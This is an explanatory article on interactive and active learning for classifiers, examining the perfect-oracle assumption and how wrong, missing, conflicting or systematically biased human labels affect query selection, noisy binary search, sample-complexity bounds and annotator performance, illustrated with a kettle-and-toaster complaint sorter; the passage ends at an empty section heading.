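# The perfect-oracle assumption in interactive learning: what happens when human feedback on a classifier is wrong, missing or based on misunderstanding

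## The interactive learning loop and the perfect-oracle assumption

In interactive learning, a person trains a computer model by exchanging questions, predictions and feedback with it over many rounds. Most research on it concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. The person supplies the correct class for some of the inputs, and the program generalises from those to the rest. Researchers have mostly designed and tested such systems as if the person understood every question and always answered it correctly, at a fixed cost. This is called the perfect-oracle assumption, after the term in learning theory for a source that answers a learner's questions.

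### How the loop runs

Suppose a company that sells kettles and toasters has 5,000 written complaints and wants to send each one to the right repair team. A clerk could read only some of them and give each of those a label, the name of the class it belongs to (here "kettle" or "toaster"). A program called a classifier could then work out from the labelled complaints which words go with which product. This process is called training, and anyone who supplies labels, like the clerk, is an annotator.

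Labels are usually the expensive part. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, or nearly seven hours for one minute of talk. Interactive learning tries to get by with fewer labels by spending them well:

1. The clerk labels a few complaints, say ten, and the program trains a first classifier on them.
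2. The classifier scores the other 4,990, and a selection rule picks one.
3. The system shows that complaint to the clerk and asks which product it concerns.
4. The clerk answers.
5. The system adds the answer to the labelled set and retrains the classifier.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget, say 200 labels, runs out.

The assumption enters at step 5. In the standard cycle, as Settles describes it, the new example joins the labelled set and ordinary training continues. The system does not record whether the clerk hesitated or whether a colleague would have disagreed. If the clerk marks a kettle complaint "toaster" by mistake, that label counts as much as any other.

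When the labels are correct, a classifier needs fewer of them if it chooses which examples to ask about. Settles trained a classifier to tell Usenet posts about baseball from posts about hockey, using a collection of 2,000 posts. After 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy when it chose which posts to ask about and 73% when the posts were chosen at random. The collection already included the correct label for every post, so the experiment looked up each answer instead of asking an annotator.

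### Choosing what to ask

The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example the current classifier is least certain about. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) describes the method for documents. Uncertainty sampling works with any classifier that gives a measure of certainty, usually a probability, with its predictions.

Suppose the classifier gives the complaint "it leaks when I fill it" a 0.97 probability of being about a kettle, and "the switch burnt my hand" a probability of 0.51. If those figures are sound, it has a 3% chance of being wrong about the leak and a 49% chance of being wrong about the switch. Entropy, the standard measure of how much information the learner would gain from an answer, is about 0.19 bits for the leak and almost exactly 1 bit for the switch. The maximum for a question with two possible answers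 is 1 bit, so the system asks about the switch.

That calculation assumes the annotator's answer is correct. Uncertainty sampling accounts for the classifier's uncertainty but not the annotator's. The complaint about the switch names no product, so a clerk with nothing else to go on may be guessing too. If the guess is no better than a coin toss, it carries no information about the product, however high the classifier's entropy.

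With more than two classes, "least sure" has several meanings, and they can point to different examples. Let the company also sell vacuum cleaners, and take two complaints with these predictions:

| | Kettle | Toaster | Vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Complaint B | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

A rule that uses only the top probability picks B, because B's top probability is 0.45 and A's is higher, at 0.50. Margin sampling uses the gap between the top two classes and picks A, whose gap is 0.02 compared with 0.17 for B. Entropy over all three classes also picks B, which has 1.54 bits compared with 1.12 for A. Settles reports that experiments comparing these rules gave mixed results, and suggests that the best choice may depend on the application.

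Lewis and Gale also pointed out that the method needs a classifier that produces usable certainty scores after very few labels. If the starting classifier is poor, the system may sample more or less at random for a long time before it finds any examples of a rare class.

### Who picks the examples, and who corrects whom

The complaint sorter above uses active learning, the form of interactive learning in which the model chooses the examples to be labelled. In machine teaching, the person chooses them, so the clerk would look through the complaints for ones the classifier ought to see and label those. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a database tool called Query-by-Browsing that works this way. The user marks some records as wanted and others as unwanted, and the system infers a database query that would separate them. If the query is wrong, the user adds more examples.

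In a mixed form, the system shows its own prediction and the person accepts or corrects it. The clerk, for example, sees the complaint with "kettle" already filled in. Some systems add a local explanation of why the model made that one prediction and let the person correct that too, since an expert might agree with the output but reject the reason for it. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, include this inspection of outputs and feedback on intermediate results in their definition of the whole field. A few systems also query a label that seems to contradict an earlier one and show the person the similar example they labelled differently. Dix and colleagues call this skeptical learning.

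In theory, a person who chooses examples well can outperform any active learner. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) consider rules that require certain features to have certain values, where each example has six yes-or-no features. Seven well-chosen examples are always enough to identify such a rule, while a learner that picks its own questions may need from 10 to 64.

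People do not find the seven examples on their own, though. Cakmak and Thomaz had subjects teach a simulated agent concepts such as "house", an object with a pink triangle on top and a square below, with ten subjects in each condition. Without instructions, subjects did much better than random selection but fell short of the optimum. Instructions helped, but most subjects still lost track of which features they had already varied. Subjects did best when they followed instructions for the first examples and then let the learner ask the remaining questions; everyone in that group taught the whole concept. Machine teaching is therefore harder for the person than active learning, because choosing a useful example requires knowing what the learner has not yet worked out.

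### Where the oracle came from

The word "oracle" belongs to a branch of theory in which the questions did not have to be answered by a person. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, asked how a program could identify an unknown set by putting questions to oracles. In her poker example, the set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query is a question about one case, such as whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, to which the oracle answers no. Asking an annotator to label a complaint is also a membership query. An equivalence query tests a whole hypothesis, for instance that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value. If the hypothesis is wrong, the oracle says so and returns a counterexample.

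In this setting, assuming correct answers let theorists treat the number of questions as a property of the problem and the algorithm, and prove bounds on it. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) considers only learning "in the absence of noise" and shows the benefit of that restriction. Suppose a learner has to find a single cut-off point on a line from 0 to 1. It asks about the midpoint, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. Ten questions narrow the cut-off to an interval about a thousandth of the line long. Random examples narrow it much more slowly, because more and more of them land in stretches that earlier answers have already settled.

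Cohn and colleagues extended the idea to harder problems using the region of uncertainty, the set of points on which at least two rules that fit every answer so far still disagree. A learner that asks only about points in this region learns something from each answer, and the region shrinks. It can ignore all other points because no earlier answer was wrong.

One of their tests came close to meeting that condition. The task was to predict whether an electrical power system was secure or at risk of overload and brownout. The oracle was a set of equations, which were slow to solve but dependable and, unlike a person, not subject to fatigue. One round of selected questions gave modest gains over random sampling. With 2,500 examples, the error was 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for random sampling. With 800 examples, the figures were 5.17% and 5.47%.

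Angluin wrote that a human expert might be unable to answer equivalence queries correctly, and that in any practical setting the answers to every type of query would probably contain errors. Some would be random, and others would come from "consistent ignorance or bias of the informant". Researchers nevertheless kept assuming a perfect oracle when they moved to human annotators. In 2020, Chakraborty's *Asking the Right Questions to the Right Users* still described infallible oracles as the traditional set-up. *Active learning*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, defines the method as querying an oracle, "usually a human annotator".

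### The parts of the assumption

Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, separated the assumption into four parts and proposed an algorithm that does without them. The assumption is that the oracle is individual (there is only one), infallible, indefatigable (it always answers) and insensitive to cost (its answers are free or all have the same price).

Using a single annotator rules out disagreement and also hides whether the best way to choose questions depends on who answers them. Settles recounts an experiment by Baldridge and Palmer in which an expert and a novice annotated text in a rare language. The expert worked more efficiently when the learner chose passages it was uncertain about, while the novice worked more efficiently when passages were chosen at random.

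The assumption that the oracle is never wrong draws the most attention, but Settles points out that some examples are hard for anyone to label and that people become distracted or tired. The assumption that the oracle always answers also fails, though less noticeably. A clerk who cannot tell whether a complaint concerns a kettle or a toaster may skip it, even though the learner selected that complaint because its label was expected to be especially useful.

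The case for active learning rests on needing fewer labels, but even a few labels can be expensive if the chosen examples are slow to label. Settles and co-workers measured real annotation costs on four datasets. In some domains the cost varied considerably between examples, and it could also depend on the annotator. A learner that ignored these differences could do no better than random selection. The price of a label can also be related to its accuracy. *Cost-Accuracy Aware Adaptive Labeling for Active Learning* (2021) describes online marketplaces where workers differ in skill and price, and where the relation between pay and quality changes with the time and the task.

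A fifth part of the assumption usually goes unstated: the person understands the question and whatever the model displays. An early attempt to put query learning into practice failed on this point. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) describe it in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*. In 1992, Lang and Baum used membership queries to train a network to read handwritten digits. The algorithm composed its own images to ask about, typically something like a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people gave very inconsistent answers. Those answers were hardly mistakes, since the images had no correct label. Angluin and colleagues responded with a model in which the oracle may say "I don't know", and in one version the finished classifier may classify such cases either way. They reasoned that if a person cannot say what the blur is, it does not matter how the program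 classifies it.

People can misread sensible questions too. Suppose a customer writes that their toaster arrived with a kettle's power cable, and two clerks are asked to name "the product". One names the toaster, because the customer bought it, and the other names the cable, because it is the part that is wrong. Each has correctly answered the question as they read it. Understanding the question should therefore be treated as a separate assumption from infallibility. If every clerk reads the question in the same unintended way, they will all agree, and asking more of them will not reveal the problem.

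In the complaint sorter, the assumption can fail in these ways:

- Wrong answers: the clerk marks a kettle complaint "toaster".
- Missing answers: the clerk skips complaints that are long or unclear.
- Conflicting answers: two clerks label the same complaint differently, or one clerk does so on different days.
- Answers shaped by the display: the screen already says "kettle", and the clerk accepts a label that they would not have chosen unprompted.
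- Corrections based on a wrong idea of the model: the clerk sees "water" among the reasons for a "kettle" prediction, takes it for a fluke, and tells the system to ignore a word that was helping.

Any system that asks for labels can receive wrong, missing or conflicting ones. It can sway the person labelling, or prompt a misguided correction, only if it shows its predictions or its reasons. But if it hides them, the person has little idea of how the training is going. Cakmak and Thomaz report from an earlier experiment that people often found a constant stream of questions annoying, and that it worsened their understanding of what the learner had learned.

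## How wrong labels mislead a learner that chooses its own questions

A wrong label is one bad item among many for a learner that takes its examples at random, but if the learner chooses its own questions, the label also affects which ones it chooses next. One early error can therefore send the rest of the questions to the wrong place. The clearest example is the search for a cut-off point, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

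### A search by halves

Suppose the kettle and toaster company has photos of 1,000 scorched toasters, numbered from least to most scorched. From some number upwards, the toasters are unsafe and the company should replace them. The learner has to find the first unsafe toaster, which is number 300. It uses bisection, as in Cohn and colleagues' example, halving the remaining range with each question. It first asks the clerk whether toaster 500 needs replacing. "Yes" means the first unsafe toaster is number 500 or lower, and "no" means it is higher. Ten correct answers are enough to find it among 1,000 candidates.

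Now suppose the clerk gives the wrong answer one time in ten, at random. The search ends in the right place only if all ten answers are right, and the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Suppose the clerk gets the first question wrong and says that toaster 500 can stay in use. The learner drops numbers 1 to 500 and searches the rest. The clerk correctly answers "yes" to the nine remaining questions, which leads the learner to put the cut-off at number 501 and treat 201 unsafe toasters as safe. The size of the error depends on when the clerk slips. If the other answers are right, a wrong first answer shifts the cut-off by about 250 places on average, and a wrong last answer shifts it by one.

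All nine answers pointed back towards the first question, a warning that the first answer might be wrong. Without an error, this happens only if the cut-off is exactly 501, one of the 500 remaining places. Plain bisection cannot act on the warning because it has already discarded the half that contains the true cut-off.

Early active learners for harder problems had the same weakness. The method of Cohn and colleagues keeps only the rules that fit every answer so far, so one wrong answer permanently removes the correct rule. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) point out in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* that when no rule fits all the labels, such algorithms may never reach the best classifier, however many labels they request. They instead give every example some chance of selection and weight each label by the inverse of that chance, so a label that the learner had a one-in-five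 chance of requesting counts five times. The learner therefore never stops sampling any region entirely, and they prove that it converges on the best classifier in its class.

### Asking again, and reweighting

The obvious way to fix the toaster search is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With five answers per question, the majority is wrong only if at least three answers are, which happens about 0.9% of the time if the clerk's errors are independent.

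| Answers per question | Error of the majority | Total questions | Chance of finding the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 30 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 50 | 92% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 70 | 97% |

Voting is inefficient because it puts the same effort into every question, including those whose answers later ones would have confirmed. Probabilistic bisection needs far fewer questions because it never discards a candidate. It gives each of the 1,000 possible cut-offs an equal starting weight and asks about the toaster that splits the total weight in half. It then multiplies the weight of every cut-off that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other one by 0.1, and rescales the total to 1. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes an early version by Horstein, who was working on how to transmit a number over a line that garbles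 some of the bits. Each bit indicates on which side of the receiver's current median the number lies.

After the same wrong "no" about toaster 500, candidates 1 to 500 keep 10% of the weight. The next question is about toaster 722, and the correct "yes" raises their share to 18%. Correct answers about toasters 599 and 530 raise it to 32% and then 58%. These three correct answers have made up for the wrong one, and the fifth question is about toaster 429, which is in the half that plain bisection discarded.

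Finding one cut-off among 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. A correct yes-or-no answer can supply 1 bit, but if the source errs 10% of the time, each answer supplies only 0.53 bits, which is 1 minus the entropy of the errors, H(0.1) = 0.47. The learner therefore needs about 19 questions (10 divided by 0.53).

This is only the leading term. The upper bound in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) adds terms that grow more slowly than the number of bits but are not negligible when there are only 10 bits to find. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound that also depends on the acceptable chance of failure. For an 8% chance, which the 50-question vote achieves, the two main terms of this bound add up to about 20 questions on average.

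### Corrections to a whole model

*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) applies the same reweighting to a different setting, in which the learner proposes a complete model and the user either accepts it or points out one mistake. This is close to Angluin's equivalence query, except that the feedback is correct only with some probability p above one half. Otherwise it can be arbitrary or even deliberately misleading.

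The method treats the candidate models as points in a network, with a link from each model to every correction a user could suggest. The only requirement is that a correct suggestion lies on a shortest path from the proposed model to the right one, so correct feedback is always a step in the right direction. The user does not need to know about the network. In the toaster example, the network is a line of 1,000 cut-offs, the user says "too high" or "too low", and the method amounts to probabilistic bisection.

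In each round, the learner proposes a model near the weighted middle of the network. It then multiplies the weight of every model that fits the user's correction by p, and the weight of the others by 1 − p. With N candidates, it needs at most log₂ N rounds if the feedback is perfect, and about log₂ N / (1 − H(p)) rounds, plus lower-order terms, if the feedback contains errors.

Suppose the company wants to rank ten repair jobs by urgency, and the user can say only that two neighbouring jobs are in the wrong order. A learner that makes each swap may need 45 rounds. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings, so reweighting needs at most 22 rounds if every correction is right, and about 41 to leading order if one in ten is wrong. But with reweighting, the next ranking may look very different from the last, which could puzzle a user who asked for a single swap.

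Errors also make the computation harder. When all the corrections are right, the learner can efficiently draw a random ranking that fits them, which is enough to find a good next proposal. When corrections can contradict each other, the learner has to draw each ranking with probability proportional to its weight. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that for some error rates no efficient algorithm can do this, even approximately, unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

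The framework is also demanding for the user, who must be sure that a model contains no mistakes before accepting it.

### When the same mistake comes back

Voting and reweighting both assume that each answer's error is independent of the others. If the clerk is distracted one time in ten, asking again about the same toaster gives another chance of a right answer. But if the clerk has looked at toaster 500 and wrongly decided that it is safe, asking five times produces the same wrong answer five times.

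Suppose the clerk has a fixed opinion of every photo, so asking again doesn't help, and 10% of those opinions, scattered among the photos, are wrong. The vote of five now fails 10% of the time instead of 0.9%, and the chance of finding the cut-off drops back to 35%, even though the learner asks 50 questions. Reweighting does better because it can gather evidence from different toasters, but it still cannot pin down the cut-off to the exact toaster. If the clerk is always wrong about toaster 300 and right about its neighbours, every answer fits a cut-off of 301.

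A clerk with the wrong standard is worse. Suppose the clerk thinks toasters become unsafe at number 400 instead of 300. The clerk is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 toasters, the same 10% as before, but the answers are all consistent with one another, so nothing in them suggests an error. Plain bisection, voting and reweighting all end at 400, and more questions only make the learner surer of the wrong cut-off.

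### Models of label noise

Theorists classify label noise by their assumptions about where errors occur. Here, q is the probability that a particular example gets the wrong label.

In random classification noise, q is the same for every example and lies below one half. The distracted clerk is an example. Bounded noise (or Massart noise) lets q vary between examples, up to a fixed limit below one half. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines both. Under bounded noise, the clerk might be wrong 1% of the time about a charred toaster and 40% of the time about a faintly browned one. The correct answer is still more likely than the wrong one for every photo, so enough independent answers will reveal it.

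Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, work out how many labels a learner needs under each kind of noise. For a cut-off, bounded noise with limit b multiplies the number of labels by about 1/(1 − 2b)², ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 1.6 for a limit of 10%, 25 for 40% and 100 for 45%. The number rises steeply as answers approach coin tosses, but the learner keeps the main benefit of halving, which is that greater precision takes only a few more questions.

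Tsybakov noise instead lets q come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that few examples are that doubtful. The share of examples with q within g of one half is at most a constant times g^(α/(1−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1 and a higher α means fewer doubtful examples. Errors usually become more common near the boundary. If q is one half at the cut-off and falls in a straight line on either side, the share within g of one half is proportional to g, and α is 1/2. To come within e of the lowest possible error rate, an active learner then needs on the order of 1/e labels, while a passive learner, which gets labels for examples drawn at random, needs on the order of 1/e^1.5. For e = 0.01, that is 100 labels compared with 1,000, before constants and logarithmic factors.

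The agnostic case assumes nothing about where errors fall or why. The learner chooses from a set of classifiers, and the best of them disagrees with the labels at some rate v. The theory treats these disagreements alike, whether they come from a careless labeller, from photos that nobody could judge, or from classifiers that are all too simple for the task.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies passive learning when the labels come from a fixed rule that the learner's classifiers may be unable to match, as with a clerk who always gives the same answer to the same photo. This consistency makes learning easier if any two of the classifiers differ on only a limited number of examples. If that number is unlimited, the number of labels needed in the worst case grows with 1/e², as it does in the full agnostic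 case.

### What errors cost in labels

The agnostic bounds depend on two more quantities. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of examples that the set of classifiers can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the set is. For cut-offs, d is 1, because no cut-off can call one toaster unsafe and a more scorched one safe.

The disagreement coefficient, t, measures how well the learner can narrow down where to ask. Classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of the examples may each differ on different examples. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all values of r, between the share of examples on which at least one of these classifiers differs from the best one and r itself. For a cut-off, those examples lie within a fraction r on either side of the best cut-off, so they make up 2r of the total and t is 2.

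Passive learning needs about d(v + e)/e² labels to come within e of the best achievable error, v. Disagreement-based active learning asks only about examples on which the classifiers not yet ruled out disagree. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) gives the number of labels it needs as about t·d(v²/e² + log(1/e)). Both formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the number of labels grows but can't be used to calculate how many a project will need.

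| Best achievable error v | Excess error e | Passive learning | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 d | 4.6 t·d |
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 d | 6.9 t·d |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 600 d | 30 t·d |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 51,000 d | 2,500 t·d |

Without errors, a passive learner needs ten times as many labels to become ten times as precise, while an active learner needs only 50% more. When the best classifier disagrees with 5% of the labels, both need about 85 times as many for the same improvement. Active learning still needs fewer labels than passive learning, by a factor of about 20/t, but this advantage no longer grows with the precision required. For a cut-off, the formulas give about 60 labels for active learning and 600 for passive learning at the lower precision, and 5,000 and 51,000 at the higher.

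The coefficient t can cancel even that saving. Suppose a toaster is faulty only if its scorching falls between two limits, and few toasters are in that range. The range could be almost anywhere, so the learner can rule out very little. Then t can reach about 1/(v + e), which is 17 or 20 for the figures in the table.

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed this obstacle with a new algorithm. The leading term in the number of labels it needs has no such coefficient and, for every set of classifiers, is smaller than the number passive learning needs by a factor proportional to v.

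No algorithm can do much better than that in the worst case. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that any active learner may need on the order of v²/e² labels, and Beygelzimer and colleagues raised the bound to d·v²/e². Their proof uses d examples, one of which is very common and always gets the same label. The others are rare, and the annotator labels each of them almost at random, slightly favoring one label, which the learner has to identify. For v = 0.05 and e = 0.01, the annotator gives the favored label 64% of the time, and identifying it takes on the order of 49 answers per example. For e = 0.001, the figure is 52%, and identifying the label takes about 2,700 answers. An active learner can skip the common example, which would use up 86% of random draws in the first case, but it still needs that many answers for each rare example.

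Asking a different type of question does not avoid the bound either. *Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) lets the learner show the annotator a set of examples and ask for one that belongs to a given class. People can answer such questions quickly, and when the answers contain no errors, the learner can need far fewer queries. In the agnostic case, however, the number needed is still on the order of d·v²/e².

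### Error measured against the annotators

In all these theorems, a classifier's error is the rate at which it disagrees with the labels the annotators would give, not with the true labels. If the annotators' errors are random, the classifier that best predicts their labels is also the correct one, but if the errors are systematic, the learner converges on the annotators' concept rather than the true one.

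The two clerks who are wrong 10% of the time show how misleading the measured error can be. The correct cut-off disagrees with 10% of the distracted clerk's labels, so v is 0.1 and the problem looks noisy. The other clerk draws the line at toaster 400. That cut-off fits every label, so v is 0 and the problem looks noise-free. The theory guarantees fast learning in this case, and the learner quickly reaches a classifier that gets 100 toasters wrong. Checking it on new labels from the same clerk would show no errors.

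More independent answers bring the learner closer to the truth when each example is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one. When some examples are more likely to get the wrong label, as toasters 300 to 399 are, more answers about them only confirm the mistake. An average error rate does not show whether the learner faces such examples.

*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) notes that Kääriäinen's lower bound holds even when a fixed rule, rather than chance, determines every label. An annotator who labels consistently can therefore still slow learning if their rule is too complex for the learner's classifiers. If the annotator's mistakes follow a simple rule, the learner quickly settles on a wrong classifier.

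### Why queried labels are worse than average

The annotator's error rate also depends on the learner, because the learner chooses which examples the annotator labels. Uncertainty sampling selects the examples the classifier is least certain about, and people often find the same examples hard.

Suppose 10% of the company's complaints are unclear, and the clerk mislabels 30% of those and 2% of the rest. The clerk's error rate across all complaints is 4.8%. If uncertainty sampling draws 70% of its questions from the unclear complaints, 21.6% of the labels it receives are wrong. A manager who tested the clerk on a random sample would expect about 4.8%, less than a quarter of the actual rate. The problem can get worse as training goes on and the easy questions run out, and researchers have measured that people label late queries less accurately.

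Systematic errors can concentrate in the same way. If the learner uses binary search to question the clerk who draws the line at 400, it asks about toasters 500, 250, 375, 438, 407, 391, 399, 403, 401 and 400. Three of the ten answers are wrong (375, 391 and 399), although the clerk is wrong about only one toaster in ten overall. The search closes in on the clerk's boundary, and the clerk's mistakes lie next to it.

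*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) notes that adversarial errors can do great damage while making up a very small share of all labels, because they can be concentrated in rare regions that a learner queries repeatedly. For example, bisection always starts at toaster 500, so an error in that one label out of 1,000 moves the cut-off from 300 to 501. A learner that labelled 50 toasters at random would have a 5% chance of including the wrong label, and the labels of nearby toasters would contradict it.

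Less contrived errors appear to do moderate damage. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling on three public datasets (breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals). A simple classifier started with 20 correct labels and acquired 100 more, and Uy repeated each run with 100 random seeds. In one condition, a program flipped each new label with the same probability. In the other, the probability was higher for examples that a separate model judged more difficult, but the average was the same. Uy tested average error rates of up to 30%.

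With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) averaged over the run. On the tumour data, errors concentrated on hard examples reduced this lead by about one percentage point more than evenly spread errors did, at six of the eight error rates. On the other two datasets, the effects of the two kinds of error did not reliably differ. Even with 30% of labels wrong, uncertainty sampling was on average no worse than random sampling on any dataset.

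Uy also tested whether errors near the boundary do more harm than the same number of errors elsewhere. He raised the rate of evenly spread errors until the learner received, on average, the same share of wrong labels in both cases. The errors on hard examples did no detectable extra harm, and on the telescope data they did less harm at two of the error rates. If this holds more widely, querying hard examples is a problem mainly because more of their labels are wrong, and repeated labelling could reduce the number of wrong labels as long as the errors are independent.

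Two conditions made the experiment easier for the learner. The first 20 labels were always correct, which ruled out the early errors that do the most damage to a search by halves. And no example had more than a 45% chance of a wrong label, so the correct answer was always more likely. This second condition doesn't hold when a clerk applies the wrong standard.

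## When and why people give wrong, missing or conflicting labels

The harm a wrong label does depends on whether the mistake is random or systematic, which depends on why the person made it. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate the causes using a method from survey research and psychological testing. Some examples are hard for everyone. Some annotators have lasting weaknesses, such as a lack of medical knowledge. The same annotator may be tired one day and alert the next. Two careful annotators may also understand the question differently.

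### Time pressure and workload

At Malmö University, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023), in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, tested how annotators perform when they have too much to look at. Eighteen volunteers labelled photos of cats and dogs, a task that needs no expertise. The photos arrived in one, three, six or nine parallel streams of 30 images each. Each screen showed one photo per stream and always lasted four seconds (three in the printed instructions), so volunteers with nine streams had 0.44 seconds per photo.

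For each stream, a logistic-regression model, which turns a weighted sum of an input's features into a probability, learned from scratch and updated itself after every label. Once it had enough labels to make predictions, the screen showed its guess as a preselected button. Participants could change the guess or leave it, and a guess they left untouched went back to the model as a label. The system could not distinguish a participant who agreed from one who had not looked, so inattention became training data. If the guess was wrong, the model learned its own mistake. (The guess can also sway people who do look, an effect called anchoring.)

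Participants did each workload twice. In the machine-teaching version they saw every photo and decided which labels to change. In the combined version, an active-learning rule hid the photos for which the model's predictions had low entropy. Tegen and colleagues then ran the same image sequences with a simulated annotator that was always right.

With one or three streams, the models trained by people did about as well as those trained by the simulated annotator, and showing every photo worked as well as hiding some, or slightly better. At six streams, people labelled less accurately, and the models they trained started behind the simulated annotator's but caught up towards the end. At nine streams, the labels were worse still and the models did not catch up, though hiding photos gave better results than showing them all. On 200 photos kept out of training, the models from the machine-teaching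 version got steadily worse with more streams, while those from the combined version stayed fairly level.

Hiding photos helped because it directed people's attention to the predictions most likely to need correcting. On average, the system showed 62% of the photos, so a participant with nine streams had five or six photos to check instead of nine. The model classified 85% of the hidden photos and 64% of the visible ones correctly, so about 80% of its wrong guesses were on the screen. Nobody could correct the 15% of hidden photos that the model got wrong, so hiding makes little sense when people have time to check everything.

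All participants went through the workloads in the same order, from one stream to nine, and saw the machine-teaching version first each time. Practice may therefore explain some of the benefit of hiding, and tiredness may explain some of the decline at nine streams, although the session took only 20 to 25 minutes.

### Skipping compared with guessing

An annotator who runs out of time can skip a question or guess. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2020) simulated both behaviours in *The Effects of Reluctant and Fallible Users in Interactive Online Machine Learning* and found that the type of classifier determines which is better for the learner. Their simulated users either failed to give a label (reluctant) or gave a wrong one (fallible) up to 50% of the time. After a missing label, the learner could not get a new label for 200 more examples, because a distracted person will probably still be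 distracted a moment later. The data were an artificial set with five classes and sensor recordings of ten people doing 12 physical exercises.

Wrong labels harmed the naive Bayes classifier less than missing ones did. The classifier here summarised each class by the average values of its features, and random errors partly cancel out in an average, so more labels helped even if some were wrong.

Two other classifiers did better with missing labels. Nearest-neighbour classification used the three most similar labelled examples, so a couple of wrong labels among them could cause a wrong prediction. Wrong labels did the most harm to the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes. The harm was especially large on the artificial data when the classifier selected which examples to have labelled. It measured uncertainty by an example's distance from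 the boundary, so once wrong labels had misplaced the boundary, it also selected the wrong examples.

The simulated users made errors at random, which favours naive Bayes. But a person who always mistakes jogging for running would shift the averages for both classes. In the machine-teaching version, the simulated user also noticed every wrong prediction, even when it supplied a wrong label. Tegen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who is unsure of the right answer may not notice that the model is wrong.

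### Difficult examples

A more realistic simulated annotator makes more mistakes on harder examples. Du and Ling (2010) proposed an early version in *Active Learning with Human-Like Noisy Oracle*. According to *Active learning with human heuristics* (Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues, 2024), the chance of a wrong label in that version depends on the probability of the example's most likely class, calculated from the correct labels. In the complaint sorter, a complaint whose most likely class has a probability of 0.97 would be easy for the annotator, and one at 0.51 would be hard.

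Uy used this formula to simulate errors that concentrate on hard examples:

q = r + g(d − m)

Here q is the chance of a wrong label, r the average error rate, d the example's difficulty from 0 to 1, and m the average difficulty. The slope g is small enough to keep every q between 0 and 45%. If r is 10% and m is 0.25, g is 0.36, so the annotator mislabels the easiest possible example 1% of the time and the hardest 37%.

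Human errors cluster on particular examples. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their model estimated that a typical annotator departed from the consensus label on about 6% of the clear pairs and 35% of the ambiguous ones, a roughly ninefold difference in odds. Sentence length and shared vocabulary barely predicted these departures.

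However, Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotators' own labels, so part of the difference comes from how they identified the pairs. A learner cannot use the result to recognise ambiguous pairs before anyone has labelled them.

Researchers can deliberately make images harder to label by corrupting them. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) compares simulated label noise with CIFAR10-H, a collection of human labels for small photos. Noise based on corrupted images resembled the human disagreement more closely than another kind of example-dependent noise did, and mild corruption generally gave the closest match.

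People may also use shortcuts to label hard cases. Ravichandran and colleagues simulated annotators who followed simple rules, such as checking at most three features in turn or counting the features that favour each class. One rule distinguished two varieties of raisin by two measurements of their shape. Across 15 datasets, these rules mostly failed on examples with middling values of the important features. Active learning did much worse with the resulting labels, and sometimes worse than random selection.

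Uncertainty sampling was more robust in Uy's simulations, probably because the simulated errors were independent, while a shortcut produces the same error on every similar example. But Ravichandran and colleagues did not test any people, and their results apply to real annotators only if they use shortcuts like these.

### Lack of expertise

Experts label more consistently than non-experts, but they are still far from perfect oracles. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), both groups labelled techniques of social influence in the same material before and after a long round of annotation. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

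| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with each other, before | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Agreement with each other, after | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Agreement with their own earlier labels | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Even the experts' agreement with their own earlier labels was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Some of the changed labels may have been improvements, because annotators can learn from the work. Experts who agree with each other may also be making the same mistakes.

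### An unsettled idea of the category

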